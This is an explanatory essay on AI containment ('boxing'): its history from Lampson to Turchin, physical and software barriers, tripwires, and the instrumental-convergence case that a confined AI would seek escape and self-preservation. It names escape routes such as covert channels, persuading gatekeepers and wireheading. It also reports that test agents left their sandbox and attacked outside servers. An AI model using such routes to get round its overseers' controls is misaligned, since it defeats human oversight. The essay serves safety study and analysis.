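# AI containment and boxing: how it is meant to work, where it fails, and incentives that make escape self-defeating

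## What it means to box an AI, and why anyone would

AI containment, or boxing, is the practice of running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators control. Today the box is usually a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files, networks and devices a program can reach. People worried about much more powerful systems have proposed stricter boxes, up to an isolated machine that answers typed questions with yes or no. Others have looked for ways to rely less on the box by designing the AI's rewards or goals so that escaping gains it nothing or ends its activity. Much of this writing concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The subject now also includes existing systems, because agents under test at OpenAI left their sandbox in July 2026 and attacked another company's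 servers.

### What counts as containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines containment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the range of abilities a human has. Containment requires operators to stop the AI from tampering with its environment without authorisation and to keep their observations of it accurate while they test it. Accurate observations matter even if the AI can't escape, because if it can edit its own logs, the operators can't rely on them to know what it is doing.

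The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes boxing more loosely, as building the AI's environment to minimise its interaction with the outside. "Minimise" is slightly inaccurate, because boxing depends on who controls the channels to the outside. An AI is still boxed, though in a larger box, if its operator deliberately gives it web access, but it has escaped if it reaches the web by a route nobody meant to open.

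An AI that persuades a gatekeeper (a person with the power to let it out or widen its access) to do so fits the definition awkwardly, because every word went through an approved channel and a human took the decisive step. LessWrong, a forum that hosts many discussions of boxing, still lists preventing such persuasion as one of the two standard challenges, alongside keeping the AI from interacting with the world. For the purposes of boxing, then, operators control a channel only if what the AI sends through it cannot steer their decisions.

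Containment limits what an AI can reach while it runs. People often confuse it with an off-switch, which ends the AI's activity. An off-switch depends on containment to keep the program where the switch can stop it. Babcock and colleagues mention commentators who take comfort from the fact that anyone can interrupt software by powering down the hardware. This is true of a program that runs on one machine in a locked room, but not of one that has copies elsewhere or understands the switch well enough to plan around it.

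Monitoring does not contain an AI by itself, because logs, alerts and people reading transcripts don't restrict what the AI can do. An operator might learn what the AI sent out only a day later. A tripwire combines monitoring with an off-switch. It shuts the AI down when a set condition occurs, such as an attempt to open a network connection. Babcock and colleagues add that the AI should be unable to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail.

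Most of what people mean by "alignment" is training an AI to have good goals. Containment is meant to work whatever the AI's goals are, and if it worked completely, those goals wouldn't affect anyone outside. The box would be unnecessary if developers could be certain the AI's goals were good. Since they can't be certain of either the box or the goals, it makes sense for them to work on both.

### Agents, rewards and goals

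In the technical sense, saying that an AI "wants" something implies much less than it does in everyday speech. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, some mechanism issues a number, called the reward, in response to what the agent does, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The reward adds up over an episode, a bounded stretch of activity such as one game of chess or one programming task.

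In the standard model, a goal-directed agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a chess program values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. A sharp move that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6. A solid move that wins 30% of the time and draws 50% has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so the program plays the sharp move. In this sense, an agent has a goal if such a calculation describes how it selects actions, which doesn't imply that it has feelings.

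An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. For a chess program, winning is a final goal and capturing the queen is an instrumental one.

An agent's utility can differ from its reward. Reward comes from outside the agent, while utility describes what the trained agent actually pursues, which might be the task, the reward itself, or something that coincided with both during training. An agent that pursues the reward itself may be able to wirehead, which means obtaining reward by seizing the mechanism that issues it instead of doing the task.

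### Limiting what an AI can do, shaping what it wants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an advanced AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Boxing is a form of capability control. So is stunting, which handicaps the AI by, for example, running it on slow hardware or giving it little memory or data. Too much stunting leaves only dull software, while too little leaves an AI that can work around its handicaps.

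Bostrom's list of capability control methods also includes tripwires, which he distinguished by what they detect. Some monitor the AI's behaviour for attempts to breach the box. Others test its abilities and halt the project if it improves faster than expected. A third kind monitors its internal processing for signs such as changes in how it represents its final goals. Bostrom thought tripwires were useful mainly during development and alongside other methods, partly because developers whose project keeps stopping will be tempted to make the tripwires less sensitive.

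The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* gives Bostrom's four varieties of motivation selection. Direct specification means writing down the goals or rules, as in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Domesticity means giving the AI goals that limit how much of the world it has reason to interfere with. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for working out what to value and leaving the AI to find the answer. Augmentation means starting with a system whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent.

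Incentives are hard to classify. Bostrom put them under capability control, next to boxing, and described them as placing the AI where it has "strongly convergent instrumental reasons not to engage in harmful behavior". John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found this confusing, since incentives seem to overlap with motivation selection. In principle, an incentive method leaves the AI's final goal unchanged and arranges the surroundings so that cooperation serves it, whereas motivation selection sets the goal. But Danaher has a point, because the example of Bostrom's he liked best involves an AI whose final goal is to collect secret number sequences that its operators hand out, and somebody has to give it that goal first. An AI that earns reward only inside its box raises the same difficulty. Giving an AI the final goal of shutting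 itself down is plainly motivation selection, even though people propose it for the same purpose.

Bostrom argued that developers have to put whichever methods they choose in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be able to stop them.

### Why a confined AI would try to leave

None of this would be worth much trouble if a confined AI had no reason to get out. The classic argument that it would have one goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, who set out to show that an AI with harmless goals can still do harm. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the underlying idea more carefully. Applied to a box, the argument needs four premises:

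1. The AI has a goal, and the goal concerns the future.
2. More resources, or more freedom from interference, would help to achieve it.
3. The AI knows this, and knows that there is something outside the box.
4. The AI can act on what it knows, and the attempt is worth its risks.

If all four are true, ordinary planning will lead the AI to try to leave, even if it doesn't resent its captors or value freedom for its own sake.

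Each method of control targets different premises. Boxing tries to limit the AI's ability to act, while keeping the AI ignorant of its situation aims to deny it the knowledge it would need. Incentives try to ensure that freedom wouldn't help the AI, or that attempting to escape wouldn't be worth the risks. Motivation selection replaces the AI's goal.

The requirement that the goal concern the future comes from Bostrom's treatment of self-preservation. An agent that still exists in the future can usually do something then to advance its goal, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if its designers didn't make survival one of its final goals. This reasoning applies much less to a myopic agent, which cares only about reward within the current episode.

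Most of the theory concerns the premise about resources and freedom. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. A box obstructs all five. Its operators can halt the system, retrain it towards different goals, and cap its computing power.

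Even an AI with a modest goal could have a reason to leave its box. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the AI continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. This assumes that the AI gives up nothing it values to get the extra resources. People who want to remove the motive for escape try to make that assumption false.

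Bostrom also qualified the thesis in other ways. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to gather resources or that face equally powerful rivals. The thesis also predicts which instrumental aims an agent will pursue, but little about the particular actions it will take. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow later used decision theory to examine the thesis, supposing that an agent's basic desires are picked at random. He found that rationality does bias such an agent towards certain kinds of choice, but he thought this was at best weak support for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. This limit on the general thesis matters less for a particular AI in a particular box, where one can ask directly whether the box obstructs the AI's goal.

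Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. Babcock and colleagues apply this to an AI being tested. If it knows about the test, it will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested, and to take control of the test environment. If it knows or guesses that there is a world outside, it will probably want to influence that too. They say this is true of many motivational systems, but "certainly not all".

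Their main example suggests that the argument holds even if the AI knows less than the list above requires. They imagine a very capable AI that aims only at a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. It explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs, which are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used bugs in the game to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the score field. If the software that reports the score to the AI can hold larger numbers, a better score is available one level further out, and perhaps another beyond that. In this story, the AI wireheads its way out of the box without knowing it was in one, and learns that humans and the internet exist only after it is running on the server.

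Bostrom allowed that people might set up a situation in which an AI's best way to pursue its goal is to promote human welfare. But he warned that if harming people later serves that goal better, the AI's behaviour will change at once, because its goal was the same all along. An incentive therefore has to hold in every situation the AI could reach, including outside the box.

### The objection that machines have no drives

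A common response is that a machine has no urge to survive or to roam unless someone builds it in. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a research blog at Utrecht University, uses chess to argue this. A chess program searches through moves and positions, and its goal of winning means nothing outside that space, which contains no power cables or people for it to treat as obstacles.

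Almost three years earlier, Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, had used the same game to argue the opposite. If the goal is to play good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess, then the machine should try to stay on. If the program above has a one-in-ten chance of being switched off before the game ends, and an unfinished game counts as 0, the value of its best move drops from 0.6 to 0.54. Anything that lowers that chance raises the expected utility, so the program has a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it to fear death. Omohundro recalls that he expected audiences to ask how to design systems that deal with this safely, but some people stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

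Part of the disagreement is over the word "drive". Omohundro uses it to mean a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most people file a tax return every year, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they care about.

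The two sides are talking about different machines. The Utrecht objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, which have no representation of an off-switch and so fail the premise about knowledge, but Omohundro's robot does represent its switch. Present-day agents built on language models are closer to the robot, because their training text is full of servers, operators and shutdowns, and their work often consists of operating computers. Their assigned task can supply the motive, so the objection has to narrow to the claim that such systems may not pursue any goal steadily enough for the rest of the argument to follow. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one system to the next.

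### Two reasons to build a box

Someone might box an AI to find out what it is like, or to get useful work from an AI they do not trust. Discussions of boxing often fail to separate these purposes, which causes confusion because an objection that is serious for one can be nearly irrelevant to the other.

Babcock and colleagues describe a box for testing an experimental system that its makers do not fully understand and that may turn out more capable than they planned. The box has to hold for as long as the tests last. The AI's outputs can stay in the laboratory, and the researchers can restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. The box must protect the test evidence. They also acknowledge that the plan is partly circular, since "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves".

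A box for an untrusted AI that is put to work has to hold for as long as the AI is in use, and it has to let some output through for the AI to be useful. If people act on the AI's answers, those answers affect the world, however narrow the channel.

One complaint about boxing is that a tight enough box makes the AI useless. Babcock and colleagues accept that restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from talking its way out but make it much less useful. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the AI to do work. It is a smaller problem for testers, though they are still affected because such an AI is also harder to study.

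An AI might behave well only until someone releases it. That could defeat the purpose of testing it in a box, because the box can hold perfectly and the test can still give the wrong result. This is less of a problem for operators who never intend to release the AI, although they still have to worry about what is in its answers. One laboratory's box also does nothing to restrain a careless competitor, which is a reason not to rely on boxed AI as a lasting arrangement. The test is still worth running, because a laboratory that has built something dangerous is better off knowing.

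## From confining programs to confining minds: 1973 to 2012

Programmers were trying to confine untrusted software long before anyone proposed confining a superintelligence. The early work dealt with ordinary programs that might leak a customer's data. Over the next forty years, people began to ask how to confine a mind that might think faster than its keepers or persuade them to let it out, and only some of the early remedies still applied.

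### Lampson's leaking program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Suppose a firm runs another company's tax program on its accounts. The program has to read the accounts to do its job, so the firm can't deny it access. Lampson assumed that programmers already knew how to stop it from reading anything else. The program could then harm the firm only by getting the taxes wrong or by passing the accounts to the program's owner. The firm would have evidence of a tax error, but generally not of a leak. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

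Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is any storage, such as a file, that the confined program can write to and an unconfined program can read. A legitimate channel has a proper purpose, but leaked information travels along with its ordinary contents. His example was the bill for the service, because the owner has to receive a copy and the program might encode information in the figures. A covert channel is one "not intended for information transfer at all". For instance, any program affects how busy the computer is, and other programs on the same machine can detect this. Later writers on computer security often use "covert channel" more broadly, to include misused storage.

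*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a later paper on secure computers, describes covert channels as typically a side effect of software that is working properly, which makes them hard to get rid of. Lampson pointed out that any effect on the machine, however small, can carry information reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. A call here means any transfer of control that the confined program causes. Total isolation would be enough to confine the program, but Lampson called it "quite impractical". Programs constantly rely on the operating system for files, memory and processor time, and each of these requests counts as a call.

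Lampson therefore relaxed the rule. A confined program may call another program if that one is also confined or if the customer trusts it. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and it has to guard every channel. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. For example, the customer can work out the bill from the owner's published rates, so the program can't encode information in it. The operating system can also force the program's use of the machine to match a pattern the customer has set, even if this means slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity.

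Lampson admitted that blocking covert channels might take a lot of resources. A customer who can accept some leakage can use fewer by limiting how fast the channels carry data. The right limit depends on the secret. At one bit per second, leaking a megabyte of accounts takes about three months, but leaking a 128-bit encryption key takes only about two minutes.

He thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, but he doubted that there was "any rigorous way" to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He based this on the examples he could think of. Later schemes have the same problem, since a list of channels can include only those that someone thought of.

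### When the program is the adversary

In Lampson's problem, the owner of the tax program decides in advance what to steal and how to collect it, and the program carries out the plan. A capable AI might form its own plan after it starts running, in response to what it finds, so nobody could discover the plan by reading the code beforehand. The AI may also find channels missing from a list that would be long enough to stop a human programmer.

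A program's output is a bigger problem when the program is an AI, confined because people fear what it might do. Lampson wanted to stop a program from sending information to anyone "except its caller". The caller could read the results without a breach of confidentiality because the data was already theirs. But the caller is one of the people a confined AI could harm, since it could give an answer that serves its own goal and the caller could act on it. Masking doesn't help, because a caller who could specify the answer in advance would have no use for the program. Operators also can't count on a bad answer leaving evidence. An accountant can recheck a tax bill, but bad advice from a system that knows more than its readers may look like good advice for a long time.

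Parts of Lampson's note still apply. He observed that people impose confinement on a program when it runs, whatever kind of program it is, so they can confine an AI too. His rule against memory would also be useful, because an AI that starts every session afresh can't build on what it learned about its operators in the last one. But the rule would seriously limit a system that is supposed to learn on the job.

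### Vinge's fast prisoner

Twenty years later Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that confinement, which he called "intrinsically impractical", would fail against a superhuman mind. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" for the point at which machines more intelligent than humans make our existing models of the future useless. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler. As Vinge read him, Drexler accepted that such machines were coming but thought people could confine them physically or with rules and use their results safely.

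Vinge argued against physical confinement with a thought experiment. You are locked in your house, with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had "little doubt" that over years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its jailers, it has about 1.9 years to think while a jailer spends one minute reading a message. An hour's lunch break gives it 114 years, and eight hours of sleep gives it more than 900. The "period of years" in Vinge's story is therefore a few minutes outside, which leaves the jailers little time to confer. Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be over 57,000 years inside.

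The argument assumes that more time to think brings more insight. Vinge himself saw a limit to this. He called a merely speeded-up mind "weakly superhuman" and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living, which presumably it wouldn't. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a faster mind isn't necessarily more intelligent. Speed helps with problems that the mind could solve anyway given enough time. Outwitting human jailers is plausibly such a problem for a mind of human ability, so the dog example doesn't refute Vinge's argument. It does mean that the million-to-one ratio can't make up for intelligence that the prisoner lacks.

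Thinking faster also doesn't give the prisoner more evidence about the jailers. If the jailers take a minute over each exchange, the prisoner sees at most sixty of their reactions in an hour. Some of the facts it needs may be unavailable inside the house, however long it thinks.

The people confining an AI control its hardware, so they can change the ratio by running the AI slowly or suspending it while they read. They would then lose much of the appeal of a fast machine.

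Vinge's other large assumption is that the jailers act on the prisoner's advice and unintentionally free the prisoner by doing so. Researchers who are only testing an AI can ignore its recommendations, but people who put it to work have to follow some of them. If they insist on understanding every proposal first, they can work only as fast as they can understand its proposals.

Competition would make that caution hard to keep up. Vinge made this argument about rules rather than boxes. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it clearly less able, and that human rivalry would favour the more dangerous versions. The same reasoning applies to slow clocks and patient checking. Vinge's case is therefore fairly strong against putting a fast confined mind to work among competitors but much weaker against keeping one in a laboratory, so "intrinsically" is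 a stronger word than his analogy supports.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed confining AI to a simulated world. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he thought evolution inside such a world was the most likely route to machines far beyond human intelligence. He also thought it was the safest, because humans would create and monitor the world. In an article published the following year, he still recommended simulated worlds but concluded that nobody could make one completely leakproof.

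Chalmers uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He says that designers who have tried to make such systems benign should still verify that they are before giving them free access to our world. Systems with physical bodies could harm people directly and compete with them for space and energy. He therefore suggests creating AI systems in a virtual world, where they can do as they like while people watch. Ideally, the laws of that world would prevent its inhabitants from getting anything out. It would contain no equivalent of the red pill in the film *The Matrix*, which lets people leave the simulation they live in.

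Chalmers then argues that this ideal is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI has to affect people in some way to be useful or even interesting to them. At the very least, somebody has to observe it, and observation carries information from the simulated world into ours. If nobody observes it, no information gets out that way, but there is also no reason to run the simulation.

This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it isn't alarming by itself, since even a light that shows whether a computer is on leaks information. The danger arises because the observers presumably have some way to open the AI's world to the outside, for example by connecting the AI to the internet. An AI that knew about them and could talk to them might persuade them to do it. Chalmers cites 2002 experiments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which people played a boxed AI and tried to talk others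 into releasing them. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence might not need a conversation. If it had access to human texts, it could model human psychology and behave in whatever way would lead its observers to let it out.

The creators would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well. They couldn't communicate with the inhabitants or tell them anything about humans, and they would have to keep the simulated world free of quirks that might reveal its designers. Chalmers doubts that they could remove every clue, and adds that a superintelligence might plan its exit merely because somebody could have designed its world. He concludes that a superintelligence that wants to escape "almost certainly will".

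That conclusion is much less secure than the point about observation. Even if some information crosses the boundary, it may not be enough for an escape, and Chalmers doesn't estimate how much would be enough. He relies instead on the system's ability, defining a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. It is hard to set limits on such a system with confidence, but that isn't quite a reason to be almost certain that it could escape.

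Keeping information out would also spoil part of the test. The observers want to know how the AI would treat people, but the AI isn't supposed to learn that people exist, so they would have to guess from how it treats the other inhabitants of its world. Telling it about humans would make the test more relevant but the world less leakproof. Developers have already given up this isolation with today's language models, which they train on enormous quantities of human writing.

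Chalmers thinks virtual worlds are still worth using for early systems, at human level or somewhat above it. If people avoid red pills and communication with the inhabitants, they can reasonably expect to observe them without handing over control, at least at first. If the systems turn out badly, people can leave them isolated or slow down the simulation. Switching it off may not be an option, because he says that would be a form of genocide if the systems are conscious. If the systems turn out well, people can open the world in stages, starting with limited communication and later giving the systems bodies in our world and access to their own code.

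A detailed simulation of a physical world would need an enormous amount of processing, and the computer running it would limit the speed and capacity of every mind inside. A less demanding design would simulate a simple physics and run the minds as separate processes. The inhabitants could examine their bodies without ever finding their brains, and Chalmers expects they would become Cartesian dualists, who believe the mind is separate from the body. They would also find it harder to access and improve their own workings. Chalmers suggests such limits may not be a bad thing, because people could study the early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion.

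### Yampolskiy's confinement problem

In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treated Chalmers's problem as one of computer security. He used Lampson's vocabulary to define the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from the people in charge of its confinement.

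Chalmers's ideal rules out every leak, so even one look at the screen violates it. Yampolskiy's definition avoids this problem by forbidding only unauthorised leaks, so researchers can look at whatever they have agreed to look at. Operators must then decide what to allow and enforce that decision, as security engineers do with other systems.

Yampolskiy accordingly defined levels of communication, from unrestricted exchange down to complete isolation. Operators can choose a strict level for a system they know little about and relax it later, much as Chalmers wanted to open his virtual world in stages. Oracles, which are AIs restricted to answering questions, fall between the extremes. They were the subject of another paper that year.

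It is harder to say how much safety each level provides. Lampson could measure a leak in bits because he was protecting data, but bits are a poor measure of influence. Ten yes-or-no answers allow only 1,024 combinations, far fewer than a page of prose allows. But if the operators ask the AI whether they should release it, and they trust the reply, one bit is enough for it to escape. The definition also leaves open the problem of an AI persuading its gatekeeper to release it, the kind of escape that worried Chalmers most.

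Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol "might delay" harm from the singularity while allowing people to benefit from superintelligence. He later worked with Babcock and colleagues on containing AGI during tests, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for the sandboxing software. But Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method.

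## Physical isolation and layers of defence

Under Yampolskiy's definition of confinement, the people in charge set the limits on communication and have to enforce them. The most direct way is to remove every physical connection they haven't approved. That takes several barriers, because each one deals with a different danger. Some people also hope that many weak barriers together will hold where any single one would fail, which depends on how often the barriers fail at the same time.

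### The physical barriers

Separate hardware means that the AI runs on computers that nothing else uses. On a shared machine, an AI can affect other people's programs, and those programs may have connections that it lacks. Separate hardware removes that risk, but an AI could still alter the machine's built-in software and leave something behind for the next test. Separation also takes more work as AI systems grow. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expected AGI to need many computers working in parallel, so operators would have to isolate a whole cluster, with its machines connected to each other but not to the internet.

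Unusual hardware might also make it harder for an AI to run anywhere else. In *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021), an attempt to combine all the known ideas for boxing an AI, Alexey Turchin thought this was weak protection because one computer can imitate another. He was more hopeful that an AI's size would slow its escape. He put the language model GPT-3 at 175 gigabytes, which would take 23 minutes to send over a link carrying a billion bits per second. An AI of one petabyte would take about three months, giving the operators time to notice.

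An air-gapped computer has no network connection to other computers. This addresses the most obvious danger, that the AI copies itself or sends instructions over the internet. But people still have to carry data in and results out, and anything harmful in that data can cross the gap too. Babcock and colleagues add that developers may create connections by accident while working around technical problems. Turchin considered moving the computer to the Moon, Mars or Pluto, where there is no internet to join by mistake. A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, which would slow the AI's use of any website, but the operators would still need a link to read its answers.

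Every working computer gives off weak radio waves, and an AI could in principle send out data by changing how it computes to vary them. Operators can block most of these waves with shielding, which encloses the machine or the room in conducting material. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues wrote that such technology was mainly military and not in common use. Civilian practice still seems to lag, since the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings.

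A shielded machine still affects its surroundings by drawing power and giving off heat. As with Lampson's slow leaks, the danger depends on what the AI tries to send. At a thousand bits per second, 175 gigabytes would take about 44 years, so a slow leak is a poor way for an AI to copy itself out. A short message could get through, but only if someone or something outside were listening.

A guarded site protects the machine from people. Babcock and colleagues worried that an employee might release the AI for ideological reasons and that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. Guards, locks and searches make both release and spying harder. Turchin would also forbid operators to carry unauthorised disks in or out, but he notes that high-security institutions have failed to prevent this, citing Edward Snowden, who took secret files from the US National Security Agency. Guards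 can't stop the AI from giving authorised staff bad advice through an approved channel.

Much current work on guarding AI facilities concerns outside attackers. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project to write a security standard that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emissions, access to air-gapped networks and unauthorised entry among the threats. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026) for the US standards agency NIST, looks for gaps in the security of AI infrastructure. Many of the same measures would help to contain an AI, but a site designed to protect an AI from thieves may give the AI access that a box would deny.

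The last physical barrier is a power supply that humans can cut. This stops a misbehaving AI only if somebody notices in time and the AI has no copies elsewhere. Turchin suggested having the machine turn itself off unless a human confirms every hour or so that it should continue. This helps if the operators are absent or unable to act, but not if they keep confirming because they have noticed nothing wrong. Operators also need to control the power supply themselves. Turchin pointed out that Amazon can turn off its cloud but its customers can't.

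### The circuit that picked up a radio signal

Designers can block only the channels they know about, and an experiment in electronics showed how easily they can miss one. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a regular rate, in this case 25,000 cycles per second. He wanted it to work without capacitors, the components that usually set the timing. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many candidate circuits, keeps those that score best and recombines them. Each candidate connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, and the algorithm scored it by running it as a real circuit.

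The score rewarded a steady output near the target frequency. It also rewarded a strong output, even noise, because evolution made no progress otherwise. Some circuits that scored well were not oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, which stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this as evolution building a radio instead of an oscillator, although ten of Layzell's twenty runs did produce oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

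Other circuits also depended on their surroundings in unexpected ways. Some stopped oscillating when a nearby soldering iron was disconnected from the mains, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on the oscilloscope Layzell used to measure them, and they failed when he unplugged it. A simulation that included the stray electrical effects he expected in the hardware didn't oscillate, so studying a model of the circuit would have missed some of what the real one depended on.

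This supports Lampson's doubt that anyone can list every channel in a complicated system, but it is only an analogy for an AI escaping from a box. The algorithm found a radio signal without planning to, because it kept whatever scored well and the score happened to reward noise. Layzell had also removed the usual constraints on circuit design, whereas ordinary digital computers force each signal to one of two levels, which suppresses most of the effects his circuits used. Software running on a normal processor can't rearrange the processor's wiring. The circuits also received signals without sending any, so nothing confidential got out.

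Babcock and colleagues considered radio tricks speculative and ordinary software flaws more pressing. Critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at. These flaws give a designer with limited time a stronger reason to distrust a box than the evolved radio does.

### What a container has to do

A perfect air gap would still leave most of the job undone. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues gave six requirements for a container in which researchers test an AGI:

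1. It blocks unintended inputs and outputs, including information that persists from one test to the next.
2. It protects logs and debugging information, so that researchers see the computation that actually took place.
3. It supports reliable checks that shut the AI down if something goes wrong.
4. It makes runs reproducible. Researchers can repeat a run with the same inputs, add more instruments and get the same result.
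5. It lets researchers restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
6. It stops simultaneous experiments from communicating with each other.

An air gap helps with the first of these but does not keep the test data or hardware intact. The authors knew of no software that met all six requirements, though they thought someone could build it mostly from existing parts.

Their 2017 guidelines divide the work into seven subproblems: predicting what the AI might want and be able to do, balancing security against usability, choosing mechanisms, managing sensitive information, allowing for human weaknesses, designing tripwires, and making the system degrade gracefully when part of it breaks. They advise starting with tripwires that respond to technical events, such as a change in the AI's code, because designers can work on these without knowing how a future AGI will reason.

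Both papers distinguish three levels of containment:

| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Similar to adopting a software library | Sandboxes, virtual machines, firewalls |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or convenience | Specialised hardware, stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of performance or usefulness | A data centre in a very inaccessible place, a few yes-or-no answers |

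They expected light containment to suit groups that don't yet have an AGI and want to make sure one doesn't escape before they notice they've built it. They thought researchers who know they may have a human-level system would probably accept medium containment. They intended heavy containment for superintelligence, but doubted that anyone in a race would accept the burden.

The 2016 paper calls a defence "heavy" if it is expensive, while the 2017 paper uses the word for a defence that its designers have strong theoretical grounds for thinking nothing could get round. A remote data centre is expensive, but its distance doesn't show that the messages operators exchange with it are safe. Some very cheap measures are also worth having, such as an off-button that people can reach.

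Because individual mechanisms are imperfect, the paper recommends defence in depth, which means using several mechanisms to protect the same thing. In this design, the AI can reach an outer layer only after breaking an inner one, and detectors are meant to alert the developers to the first break. The paper also recommends combining different kinds of mechanism, such as an air gap and a virtual machine, because two of the same kind tend to have similar weaknesses.

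### Turchin's nuclear plant

Turchin took defence in depth further by borrowing the safety design of nuclear power plants. He compared a self-improving AI to a chain reaction, in which each step makes the next stronger. A power plant keeps a limited chain reaction steady rather than trying to control an unlimited one, and Turchin proposed to do the same with an AI's abilities.

Turchin's model has four levels. The first, at the centre, is an AI designed to be as safe as its developers can make it. The second consists of systems around the AI that limit self-improvement and watch for a treacherous turn, Bostrom's term for the moment when an apparently cooperative AI turns against its operators. These systems correspond to the detectors and emergency rods that stop a reactor. The third level is the box, which corresponds to the concrete building around the reactor. The fourth consists of last-resort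 measures against an AI that has already escaped, including a scheme to make it reward itself and stop. Turchin admitted that he had simplified the nuclear safety model, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses five levels in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

Turchin gave boxing alone roughly a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI, and wrote that "if we need actual boxing, we most likely already failed". He placed his hope in combining it with all the other safety measures.

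If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances. Four layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Turchin also counted about thirty measures that operators could use at once and supposed that each fails 90% of the time. Then

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042,

so thirty very poor measures together would fail only about 4.2% of the time. The answer is sensitive to the guess about each measure. If each fails 95% of the time, all thirty fail together about 21% of the time, and at 99% the figure is 74%.

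He made a separate calculation about how often people use the AI. Suppose each question put to an oracle carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through a thousand questions safely is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. After ten thousand questions it drops to 37%. Turchin concluded that people should save the most powerful AI for a limited number of important problems and use narrower systems for the rest.

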